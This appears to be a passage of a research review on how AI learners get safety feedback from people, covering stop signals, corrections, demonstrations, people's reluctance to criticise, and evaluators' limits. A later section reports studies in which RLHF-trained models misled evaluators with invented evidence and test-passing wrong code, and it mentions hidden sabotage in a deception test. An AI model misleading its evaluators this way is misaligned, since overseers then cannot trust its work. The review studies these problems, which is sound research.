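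The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among 20,000 training frames, and the death rate fell by a factor of 20. But they made the corrections after deaths had already occurred, and some deaths continued.

Human time is the other limit. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = seconds per observation × observations per violation attempt × attempts needed

In Pong, the human supervision time was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four and a half hours. Examples came quickly because the agent often attempted violations at first. If it had attempted only one per 100,000 observations, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. A careful learner therefore takes much longer to supervise. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player can walk off ledges in many different rooms, the estimate is at least a year.

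One remedy they suggest is to call the person only when the agent is near danger or somewhere new. The agent must then recognise both, which raises the difficulties described earlier for learners that ask only in unfamiliar situations. The prohibitions in all three games were also of an easier kind, because a person could avert the disaster at the last moment, whereas someone who takes the wheel of a skidding car may already be too late.

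### Stop signals and safety labels

When a teacher blocks an action, the learner knows which action was forbidden. It learns less from a teacher who only presses "stop", because people tend to stop an agent before it reaches the danger. If the learner treats the place where it was stopped as the danger, it will learn to avoid the wrong place.

Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by modelling when a teacher presses the button:

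P(stop) = 1 − exp(−α × expected future danger)

The setting α controls how cautious the teacher is, and a second setting controls how much distant danger counts. Suppose α is 1 and the agent is heading for a hazard with a danger of 1, five steps away. The teacher stops the agent with probability 28% if each step of distance reduces the danger by 20%, and with probability 60% if each step reduces it by only 2%. The learner estimates where the hazards are from the stops it has received and from the runs the teacher didn't stop.

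In a simulation with five hazards, a simulated teacher gave the agent ten pieces of feedback in each of 100 rounds. The agent committed fewer violations than the best agent trained without a teacher and earned about five times as much reward. However, it subtracts its estimate of danger from its reward, so it still treats danger as a penalty.

The researchers also asked 100 volunteers when they would have stopped an agent in nine recorded episodes. For three of the four episodes they plotted, at least one setting of the model came close to the median human answer. This supports the model for people watching a recording, who can take their time. Someone stopping an agent in real time would probably react later and less consistently.

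A teacher can also review behaviour between training sessions. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), the teacher marks a whole stretch of behaviour as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. This saves the teacher effort, but the learner must then work out which moments were unsafe. The method gives every moment the label of its stretch, then counts a moment as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones.

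If a car passes the same harmless junction in ten stretches of driving, and six of them end in a collision further on, the learner will treat the junction as unsafe. More examples or shorter stretches reduce this error. If the teacher makes no mistakes, a dangerous moment never appears in a stretch marked safe, so the only errors are harmless moments treated as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the learned limit also respects the true one, provided that the feedback covers every state. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) also studies how to assign blame when safety feedback is sparse.

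To save the teacher more time, the method shows only runs with enough unfamiliar states. In one comparison, it asked about roughly 1,950 runs and did better than other selection methods with a budget of 2,000.

Setting the limit to zero (d = 0) did not eliminate violations. In six simulated tasks, the learner still broke the rule on between 0.01% and 1.9% of steps. Even when a standard method was given the true costs, its best run in one of these tasks broke the rule on 3.9% of steps.

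Caution also lowered the learner's reward. In a task called Car Circle, the learner earned 9.4 on average, compared with 14.3 for the best run with known costs. Comparing an average with a best run exaggerates the gap, but loosening the limit did raise the reward, which suggests that some of the caution was unnecessary. However, if the designers loosen the limit too much, they lose the guarantee.

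A script with access to the true costs supplied all of these labels. In the driving tests it had to label every step separately, because a beginner drove so badly that any longer stretch would have been unsafe. People would find labelling every step tedious, and would make mistakes that the proof doesn't allow for.

### Corrections that give only a direction

People may find it easier to nudge a robot than to label its behaviour. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the teacher says "left" or "right" while the robot moves, but not how far. The method assumes that these corrections usually point towards safety. The robot starts with many possible versions of the safety constraint, each with different weights on a set of features, and every correction rules out some of them.

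The robot's planner includes a penalty of −ln(m), where m is the remaining safety margin. The penalty is 0 when m is 1, about 2.3 when m is 0.1 and about 4.6 when m is 0.01, and it grows without limit as m approaches zero. Unlike the fixed penalty of 50, it outweighs any finite reward for reaching the boundary.

This protects the boundary that the robot has learned so far, which may be in the wrong place. Xie and colleagues therefore let the teacher trigger an emergency stop. They prove that the robot either learns a suitable constraint within a limited number of corrections or detects that none of the constraints it can represent will fit. In the second case, the designers know that they need to add features, and the teacher can stop repeating corrections that the robot cannot satisfy. They report that tens of corrections were enough in user studies with two simulated games and in tests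 with a real robot arm that poured water.

### What demonstrations leave out

Drivers going to different places obey many of the same rules, and most never state them. Lindner and colleagues try to infer such shared constraints from recordings, without knowing each driver's goal.

One method describes each driver's behaviour by averages of features such as speed or distance from other cars. If the penalty for breaking a rule is a weighted sum of these features, any mixture of safe behaviours is also safe. The learner can therefore use any mixture of the demonstrated behaviours, but no other behaviour.

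For example, suppose three safe drivers spend 2%, 4% and 6% of their time close to another car. The learner allows itself between 2% and 6%. It won't go above 6% because the true limit might be 10%, but 6% also fits the recordings. It won't go below 2% because the recordings don't show that spending less time close to another car is safer. Lindner and colleagues prove that this is the largest set of behaviours that the learner can know to be safe from safe demonstrations alone. Any behaviour outside the set would violate some constraint that fits all the recordings.

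A driver in a hurry is more informative than a relaxed one, because someone who drives right up to the limit shows where it is. But a single reckless driver can make the method fail. If one recording shows someone tailgating 30% of the time, the learner will treat that much tailgating as acceptable.

The choice of features matters just as much. Suppose some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, and the only feature is the car's average position across the road. Driving straight into the obstacle then looks like a mixture of the two. The designers have to include a feature that distinguishes hitting the obstacle from passing it.

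In a simulated crossroads, the method needed about 200 demonstrations before it earned high rewards. With fewer, the program sometimes couldn't find a driving policy within the small set of permitted behaviours, so the car stood still before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward.

Methods that inferred a reward function from the same recordings got through the junction and mostly avoided crashes, but they broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. They broke the rules much more often when they transferred the learned penalty to a new task. Lindner and colleagues think this is probably because the penalty was no longer the right size, as with the deliveries worth 60 and 200.

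With too few recordings, the learner must either stand still or take risks that nobody has approved. More recordings help only if they show someone doing the action in question. If no driver in the recordings ever reverses, the learner can't tell whether reversing is forbidden or nobody needed to do it, but it could find out with one permission query.

### Prohibitions in words

People often state a prohibition in a sentence, which the learner has to turn into a constraint. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020), agents in simulated worlds received written rules along with their tasks. Some rules limited how often an agent could do something, some required it to keep its distance from a hazard, and others applied only after a certain event. One part of the system translated the text into a representation of the forbidden states,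 and a second part used this representation to choose actions.

In the notation above, "Never step in the water" sets d to 0 and assigns a cost to each step in the water. "Don't step in the water more than twice" keeps the same cost but allows at most two violations in any run, which is stricter than allowing an average of two. "Stay out of the water once you've put on your good shoes" requires the agent to remember whether it is wearing them. If any of these details is translated incorrectly, the agent can satisfy its constraint and still break the rule.

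An agent built on a language model can read such a sentence without a separate translator, but the sentence is only part of its input, so it influences what the agent does without making any action impossible. Suppose the rule is "Don't delete any of my files", and the agent runs out of disk space halfway through a job. It might still delete some. Its designers could add a program that blocks delete commands before they reach the computer, much as the classifier blocked actions in Pong. But if the program checks only for the delete command, the agent could still empty a file by overwriting it, a gap like the one the Road Runner agent found.

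The rule is also ambiguous. The owner may strongly object to the agent moving the family photos to another disk, but not to it deleting temporary files it created itself. An agent that treats every unclear case as forbidden would leave the job unfinished. As with the carpet and the door, it could instead work out which of the unclear actions would free enough space and ask the owner about those.

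## Whether people criticise without being asked

Stop buttons, corrections and blocked actions all depend on a person intervening at the right moment. When a teacher says nothing, the learner can't tell from the silence alone whether the teacher is satisfied, missed the mistake, doesn't want to make the effort, or is too polite to mention it. If people intervened reliably, the learner could treat silence as approval and save its queries for other things.

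Much of the evidence comes from studies of people criticising other people. In those studies, researchers can often check whether someone who said nothing had noticed the problem, which is much harder with users of a program.

### A mark on the face

*"Just Letting You Know …" Underestimating Others' Desire for Constructive Feedback* (Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues, 2022) begins with a pilot study on a university campus. One researcher recruited passers-by for a survey that paid $5. Another had a mark on her face, which was a red line across her nose on the first day, a chocolate smudge on the second and smeared lipstick on the third. She asked each person a few questions so that they had to look at her, then handed them the survey, which asked whether they had noticed the mark.

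| What people did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said they hadn't noticed the mark | 57 | 27% |
| Noticed it and said nothing | 151 | 71% |
| Noticed it and told her | 4 | 2% |

Of the 155 people who noticed the mark, only 2.6% mentioned it. With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 6%. Abi-Esber and colleagues suspect that some of the 57 people who said they hadn't noticed the mark had in fact seen it, and denied it to avoid further questions or having to mention it.

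The survey also asked people why they had or hadn't told the researcher. About 40% of the comments were about her, such as not wanting to embarrass her. Another 37% were about the respondents themselves, who didn't want to seem rude or felt it was none of their business. Only 9% mentioned not wanting to make the effort. At least one person wrote "I didn't care", but the survey may still understate the role of effort, because "I didn't want to embarrass her" is a nicer reason to give.

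Just 3% of the comments mentioned that speaking up might help her. On a scale from 1 to 10, survey respondents gave an average rating of 5.7 for how much someone with a mark on their face would want to know. Many people apparently weren't sure she would welcome being told.

The passers-by had nothing to gain from telling her, and most would probably never see her again, so the study is close to a worst case for unsolicited criticism. Someone teaching a robot to wash dishes wants clean dishes, so they have a reason to point out a dirty plate. The study also had no comparison group in which the researcher asked, "Is there something on my face?", so it doesn't measure how much asking would have helped, though it is hard to imagine 97% of them keeping quiet if asked.

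### Guessing whether someone wants criticism

Abi-Esber and colleagues then ran five experiments, with 1,984 people in total, to test whether people stay silent because they underestimate how much others want to hear about their mistakes. In each experiment, some people took the role of feedback giver and others the role of receiver. The givers estimated how much the receivers wanted feedback, and the receivers rated how much they wanted it. The table shows the average ratings from 0 to 10 in the first four experiments.

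| Situation | People | Givers' estimate | Receivers' own rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined problems at work | 721 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Remembered mistakes, whether or not anyone spoke up | 398 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Real conversations between friends, roommates or partners | 100 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Remembered mistakes that nobody mentioned | 561 | 4.2 | 7.8 |

The imagined problems included a sweat-stained shirt, rude emails and repeated errors in a report. The gap was 0.8 points for minor problems and 2.2 points for more consequential ones, so people misjudged each other more when the feedback mattered more. The gap was about the same whether people imagined a stranger, an acquaintance or a close friend.

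The givers in that experiment rated their own likelihood of speaking up at 6.3 out of 10, far higher than the rate of 4 people in 155. The two figures come from different situations and aren't directly comparable, but a developer who asks users whether they would report a program's mistakes should probably expect fewer reports than their answers suggest.

In the second experiment, people who had kept quiet about a real mistake rated the other person's wish for feedback at 4.4, compared with 6.0 among those who had spoken up. A low estimate may have caused the silence, or people who had kept quiet for some other reason may have decided later that the other person wouldn't have wanted to know.

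The third experiment is harder to dismiss because the feedback was real. Fifty people each told someone close to them about something that person could change, such as reckless driving or spending too much time on their phone. Beforehand, 86% of the receivers said they would choose to get the feedback, but only 48% of the givers said they would choose to give it. After the conversation, the receivers valued the feedback at least as much as they had expected to. The givers still underestimated its value, even after seeing the receivers' reactions.

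The fourth experiment tested two ways of improving the estimates. Some givers first imagined that they had made the mistake themselves and rated how much they would have wanted to know, which closed 43% of the gap. Others imagined that a third person had delivered the feedback, which closed 24%. The first method may look more effective than it is, because people who had just rated their own wish at, say, 8 may have reused that number for the other person. The experiment measured only what people believed, so it doesn't show whether better estimates lead people to speak up.

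In the final experiment, 204 students worked in pairs in a public-speaking contest. One gave a practice speech, the other commented on it, and the speaker then gave a final version. The best speaker won $50, and the winner's partner received $25. Abi-Esber and colleagues report that the partners still underestimated how much the speakers wanted feedback, even though they could earn money by helping. Speakers who received a smaller amount of constructive feedback improved less. This doesn't prove that more feedback caused the improvement, because the experimenters didn't randomly assign how much each speaker received. A poor practice speech gives a partner more to criticise and leaves the speaker more room to improve.

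People are unlikely to worry as much about a program's feelings, but they could still underestimate how useful their comments are to it. In the first and fourth experiments, underestimating the value of the feedback explained much more of the gap than overestimating the receiver's discomfort. A person teaching a program may have even less idea of what it can use, because they may not know whether it stores comments or has already detected the mistake. A learner could reduce this uncertainty by telling its teacher how it uses criticism.

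### Who handled the data

One of the paper's four authors is Francesca Gino. Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino's Research* describes how three scientists publicly alleged data fraud in four studies that she led. The feedback paper is not one of those studies, and its author statement lists Gino as having a supporting role in developing the idea and writing the text.

The other three authors published their own account on Many Co-Authors, a website that collects information about the data in papers Gino co-wrote. In *Living #5*, they state that Gino did not collect or analyse the data for any of the studies. They also say they found the raw data and materials for every study, and that their internal audit found no problem that would affect the interpretation of the results.

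Many Co-Authors publishes such answers without checking them, so this is the researchers' own account of their paper. They have also posted the data and materials online, so others can repeat the analysis. The main result appeared in all five experiments, though the same team ran them all. A replication by an unrelated team would be stronger evidence than the audit.

### Bad news and costly lies

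Psychologists had studied this kind of silence for decades. In 1970, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described people's reluctance to pass on bad news, even though the messenger may have done nothing wrong and the news may be useful. One likely reason is that people worry the receiver will associate them with the news, according to later work by the same pair that Abi-Esber and colleagues cite.

Criticism is even riskier when one person has power over the other. In 2003, Frances Milliken and her colleagues reported that most of the 40 people they interviewed had at some point kept a concern from their supervisor. The reason they gave most often was fear that others would see them in a negative light. Managers hold back too. Abi-Esber and colleagues cite a survey across 53 countries in which only 5% of employees believed their managers gave them candid and critical feedback.

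Fear of retaliation should mostly disappear when people criticise a program, because it can't hold a grudge or deny them a promotion. But the fear could return if somebody else reads the comments. An employee whose boss chose an expensive AI system may hesitate to report that it keeps getting invoices wrong.

Gneezy, Gravert and colleagues (2017) tested whether money could overcome people's reluctance to criticise in *A must lie situation*. They studied feedback about attractiveness, which people care about but can't easily judge for themselves. Participants avoided giving accurate feedback face to face to less attractive people, even though the inaccuracy cost both sides money. Substantially increasing that cost didn't make the feedback more accurate.

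The most plausible explanation for this result is the discomfort of saying something hurtful, which Gneezy and colleagues describe as a psychological cost of delivering a negative message. For example, someone who would pay $10 to avoid an awkward moment will still lie when honesty would earn them $5. Inattention can't explain the result, because the people giving feedback had to consider the person in front of them. Laziness is also a poor explanation, since a false compliment takes about as much effort as an honest answer.

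Feedback about attractiveness is an extreme case, because the receiver can do little with it, whereas someone told about a smudge can wipe it off. Gneezy and colleagues found that people were less averse to giving negative feedback when they gave it anonymously, which is more relevant to machines. A teacher who presses a key on a computer doesn't have to see anyone's disappointment, so politeness should matter less there too.

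### More praise than criticism

In the Sophie's Kitchen studies, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people teach a virtual robot to bake a cake by sending it positive or negative rewards. People sent more positive rewards than negative ones. They also used rewards to guide what the robot would do next, although the learning program treated every reward as a judgement of what the robot had just done.

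Suppose a teacher sends a positive reward to encourage the robot to pick up the flour, just after it has put down a spoon. The program credits the reward to putting down the spoon, and the number of positive rewards rises even though the teacher wasn't praising anything. An excess of positive rewards therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people held back criticism, because some of the rewards may have been advice that people could express in no other way. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the robot's performance improved further when Thomaz and Breazeal later let people give action advice as well.

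In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Mitra and colleagues, 2024), teachers could say only "yes" and "no". Fourteen people each taught an agent that had to pick up a nut and carry it to a squirrel while avoiding three bombs. The teachers believed that a program was listening to them, but the listener was another participant, who controlled the agent without knowing its task or where the bombs were. If this participant did nothing for a while, the agent moved at random.

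Overall, the teachers said "yes" significantly more often than "no". Individually, five of the fourteen did so, and the other nine showed no significant difference. The overall result may therefore depend heavily on a few teachers, especially if they talked a lot. Knierim and colleagues had also told the teachers to speak as they would to a two-year-old, to bring out more variation in their voices. People may be more encouraging towards a two-year-old than towards a computer.

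The teachers didn't seem timid when they criticised. Knierim and colleagues found that teachers generally said "no" more loudly than "yes". A teacher can criticise rarely but forcefully, so a learner that counts words and ignores tone may miss how strongly the teacher objects.

Counting "yes" and "no" is also a poor measure of a teacher's reluctance to criticise, because the balance depends on how well the agent is doing. If the agent makes a good move 70% of the time and the teacher comments on half of all moves, good and bad alike, then 70% of the comments will be positive, even though the teacher is as willing to criticise as to praise. If only half the moves are good, and the teacher comments on 70% of the good ones but 30% of the bad ones, 70% of the comments will still be positive, even though this teacher is reluctant to criticise.

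To find out whether a teacher holds back criticism, researchers have to compare how often the teacher comments on good moves with how often they comment on bad ones. Counting "yes" and "no" answers isn't enough, because a teacher may give more praise than criticism out of politeness, but an honest teacher would do the same if the agent mostly made good moves.

### A museum full of critics

In the largest of these experiments, participants gave hardly more praise than criticism. Li and colleagues invited visitors at a science museum in Amsterdam to train an agent to play a version of Super Mario, and 561 people aged 6 to 72 took part. Each had up to 15 minutes, and pressed one key to reward the agent and another to punish it. The agent used TAMER, a method in which a program learns to predict a person's feedback and picks the actions with the best predicted feedback. The agent did not learn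 from the game's score.

The participants in Li and colleagues' study did not seem reluctant to criticise. After removing unusable data, the researchers analysed 107,395 positive keypresses and 99,702 negative ones (48% of the total). This is more than 400 keypresses per person, or about one every two seconds if everyone stayed for the full 15 minutes.

Several things probably made it easier for the museum visitors in Amsterdam to criticise the agent. They had agreed to train it, so giving feedback was their job. Pressing a key took almost no effort, they didn't have to phrase the criticism tactfully, and Mario couldn't be embarrassed. They were in a sense answering a single query from the experimenters at the start, while the passers-by on the campus had received no such invitation. The museum result therefore doesn't show that people will criticise a machine without being invited to.

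The amount of feedback these teachers gave rose at first and then fell sharply, as in earlier studies of the same method. Li and colleagues suggest that people may get tired of pressing keys. In some groups, they displayed a leaderboard comparing each visitor's agent with those of family or friends in the same room. These visitors seemed to give more feedback early on, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

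Feedback could also decline because teachers are satisfied. A teacher who has taught Mario to run to the right has less reason to comment each time he does it. An earlier experiment by Knox and colleagues, described by Li and colleagues, supports this explanation. Whenever feedback dropped, the researchers deliberately made the agent behave worse, and the teachers gave more feedback again. If the teachers had been too tired or bored to continue, worse behaviour should have had little effect.

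But the museum agents' game scores rose quickly, then fell as visitors tried to teach more complicated behaviour. For instance, some trained Mario to pick up mushrooms, which earned no points and sometimes required him to stop running or turn back. The agent then had to unlearn part of what had made it successful. A visitor who stopped giving feedback at that stage could have been pleased that Mario was collecting mushrooms or could have given up.

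Teachers can also be satisfied too early. Some people overestimated how much the robot Simon had learned and stopped teaching it. Their silence reflected sincere approval, but it was a poor guide to Simon's actual ability.

### Interrupting a coding agent

People who use an AI agent for work have a stronger reason to object than museum visitors, because they have to live with the result. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. A user gives Claude a task, and Claude edits files and runs programs until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts. Anthropic calls each stretch of work a turn.

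People with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Experience also changes how people supervise, so the higher rate may not mean that they become more critical with practice, which would be the opposite of what happened in the museum. By default, Claude Code requires approval before each action. Newer users switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience.

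A new user can object before an action happens, while someone who approves everything automatically has to interrupt it. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. They may also give Claude harder tasks, which would require more corrections. People who found Claude disappointing may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the experienced group isn't the same mix of people as the beginners.

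Many of the interruptions weren't criticism at all. Anthropic lists the most common reasons:

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| They had changed what they wanted | 5% |

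If correcting Claude or adding context is an equally common reason for interrupting among experienced users, they interrupted for that reason in about 3% of turns. The similarity to the 2.6% of people who mentioned the mark on the researcher's face is a coincidence. Everyone in the campus figure had seen the mark, while the Claude Code figure includes every turn, and many of those may have had nothing to correct.

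The interruption rate also misses complaints made after a turn ends. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user can wait for Claude to finish and then type "that broke the login page". The rate doesn't distinguish users who watched Claude work and were satisfied from users who weren't watching. To interpret the rate, Anthropic would need to know how often Claude made a mistake that the user could see, and whether the user was looking.

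There is some evidence that better work leads to fewer interventions. Among Anthropic's own employees, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The employees probably intervened less partly because they were satisfied with the work, but they may also have learned to write better instructions and come to trust Claude enough to check it less.

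Sometimes nobody is there to criticise the agent. Anthropic also studied agents that its customers had built on its models, and estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but in 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the method sometimes detected a person who wasn't supervising. A developer who relies on unsolicited criticism may therefore get less of it on the hardest tasks, where the agent probably needs it most.

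Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, but Claude's questions increased faster and were more frequent than interruptions on complex tasks. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%).

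This suggests that a learner in regular use can get much of its guidance by asking. But Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed, and that features of the product may have encouraged them. Nobody compared Claude with a version that asked less, so it is unclear whether the questions prevented mistakes that users would otherwise have had to interrupt, or simply delayed work that was already going well.

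The classifications also call for some caution, because Claude itself sorted the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying conversations. The data cover only one company's product, and nearly all of them concern software. A programmer can find a mistake by running the code, but someone who asks an agent for legal advice may not discover one for years, and will have no reason to interrupt until then.

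### Ratings and complaints

Chatbots often have buttons for rating an answer. Clicking one takes little effort and offends nobody, but the person who clicks seldom gets anything in return. Someone who gets a bad recipe can just look for another one. A low rating might improve the chatbot for other people later, which puts the user in much the same position as the passers-by on the campus.

Developers who see only the ratings can easily misread them. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 2,000 are bad. Users click "thumbs down" on 3% of the bad answers and "thumbs up" on 1% of the good ones, and leave the rest unrated. The table compares this case with two possible changes.

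| | Bad answers | Thumbs down | Thumbs up | Approval among ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2,000 | 60 | 80 | 57% |
| The chatbot makes half as many mistakes | 1,000 | 30 | 90 | 75% |
| Users become half as likely to report a mistake | 2,000 | 30 | 80 | 73% |

The approval rate starts at 57% even though 80% of the answers are good, because these users are more willing to report a bad answer than to praise a good one. The rate can also mislead a developer who only wants to know whether the chatbot is improving. When complaints fall by half, the approval rate rises by almost the same amount whether the chatbot has got better or its users have become less willing to complain.

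A complaint typed into the conversation gives the learner more information than a button press. "No, I said Tuesday" identifies the mistake and corrects it, whereas a thumbs down could be about the date, the tone or the length of the answer. Users also have a selfish reason to complain in writing, since the next answer may be better. Written complaints should therefore be more common when people need a working result and have no easy alternative. For example, people will probably correct a chatbot after spending an hour with it on a tax form, but may just close the window if they only wanted a joke.

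Written complaints come only from people who noticed a problem and thought the chatbot could fix it. A user who accepts a confident but false answer won't complain, so the mistakes that are hardest to spot will be missing from the complaints. Complaints can also be wrong, since a user may insist that a correct answer is mistaken or complain about a misunderstanding that their own vague request caused.

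The developer could pick a random sample of unrated answers and ask the users what they thought of them. If 200 users reply and 40 say the answer was bad, the developer can estimate that users find 20% of unrated answers bad, without relying on those who choose to rate answers unprompted. People who ignore the question may differ from those who reply, and nobody can report a mistake they haven't noticed. But the developer would at least hear from some dissatisfied users who had said nothing.

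## How well people can identify mistakes and hazards

A teacher who is willing to criticise must also notice mistakes, say what they are, and foresee what could go wrong later. A driving instructor may not notice that a learner didn't check a mirror, may sense that a turn went badly without knowing why, or may never mention ice because the lessons are in summer.

### Wrong answers that people accept

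In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's judgements of a language model's answers, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This rewards whatever people approve of, including wrong answers that look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's mistakes harder to notice (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). They showed people answers from models before and after RLHF without telling them which was which. In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to check an answer about a passage several thousand words long. The model had picked one of two options and argued for it. In a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it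 on tests they wrote themselves. Participants earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted approval of answers to similar questions | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of users on a public site for comparing chatbots | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
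| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the answers became barely more accurate. In the first row, people's judgments after RLHF were less accurate than random guessing.

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. In programming, the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's could pass every test the evaluator wrote and were harder to read. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazy.

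The experiment's design partly explains the programming result. Wen and colleagues knew from a pilot study that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, and they rewarded the model for passing similar tests. The result in the second row is more worrying because nobody designed that reward around the evaluators' habits. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the approval signal seems to be the cause.

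The models had only 7 billion parameters, and later experiments used stronger ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people with web access to check facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Their judgements were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The most common human answer was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini.

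People did relatively well in one of the deception tests, scoring 83% to the AI's 82%. They tended to catch attempts at manipulation, while the AI caught technical threats. In another test, people scored 42% and the AI 58%, and the AI was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations.

Neither experiment compared a model before and after training on human approval, so it's unclear whether RLHF has the same effect on stronger models. The participants also weren't specialists in the subjects they judged. But the results give little reason to expect ordinary raters to catch a strong model's mistakes reliably. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating model answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, all of which a wrong answer can have.

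### Help from a critic

One remedy is to give the evaluator a second model that looks for mistakes. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT to comment on code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code so that the researchers would know where the bugs were. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review.

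CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its comments deleted some of these false alarms and wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but their reviews still contained more false alarms and trivial complaints.

Suppose 10 out of 100 programs each have one bug. A reviewer alone finds four of the bugs and wrongly criticises two good programs. With a critic, the reviewer finds eight bugs and wrongly criticises six good programs. The learner therefore gets negative feedback on four more bad programs and four more good ones. The extra false criticism is worth accepting if a missed bug could empty a bank account, but not if most of the bugs are cosmetic.

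McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person who read its comments agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critic, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. If it flagged a quarter of all the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total, the same share as without the critic. Some people may also have agreed because the critic was persuasive.

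An AI's help can make people's judgments worse when the AI is wrong. Jain and colleagues gave people various kinds of help in judging the 280 sentences on which their AI fact-checker was least confident. When people saw its reasoning and verdict, they judged 86% of sentences correctly where the verdict was right, compared with 71% without help. Where the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than without help. When people saw only search results and quoted evidence, they judged 79% correctly where the fact-checker was right, and did no worse than without help where it was wrong.

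Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with explanations. People's accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. It rose by only 5 points on questions the model had got wrong, which could have been due to chance. People tended to stick to the first suggestion even when the second was right. So a critic may be most useful when it points to evidence and lets the person decide.

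Even that help may be temporary. When Jain and colleagues tested their raters again after more practice, the raters' accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate.

AI help can also direct people's attention to the wrong thing. Xu and colleagues had an AI break each problem into smaller questions and pass the ones it was unsure about to a person. This did not improve results on any of the three deception tests. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be deceiving the user, the system produced questions about gardening but none about whether that AI was acting suspiciously.

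### What experts leave out

Even a teacher who is good at a task may be unable to explain it. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards, the surgeons described the procedure again and could add anything they had missed.

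An interviewer then went through the recordings with the surgeons in a *cognitive task analysis*, asking structured questions about each action and the thinking behind it. The researchers used these interviews to list 26 essential steps and 14 decisions, such as how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. The table shows how much of this list each surgeon had covered while teaching.

| | Said what to do | Said how to do it | Described the decision |
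|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% of steps | 50% of steps | 43% of decisions |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. Sullivan and colleagues think the three had lost conscious access to much of what they knew. A beginner has to think about each fact and instruction, but with years of practice the steps merge into a routine that runs faster than conscious thought. Similarly, a fast typist who is asked which finger presses the C may have to mime typing to find out.

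The percentages are rough because the study included only three surgeons and one interviewer. With no independent standard for a complete description, the researchers compared each lesson with a list drawn from the surgeons' own interviews. If all three surgeons also forgot a step in the interviews, it isn't on the list, and the true share of omissions is higher. But a surgeon may have left some steps out of a lesson because the student could see them.

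*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar study of an emergency procedure that opens a patient's airway through the neck. This time, three additional surgeons helped produce the standard list. The three who taught left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, and explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

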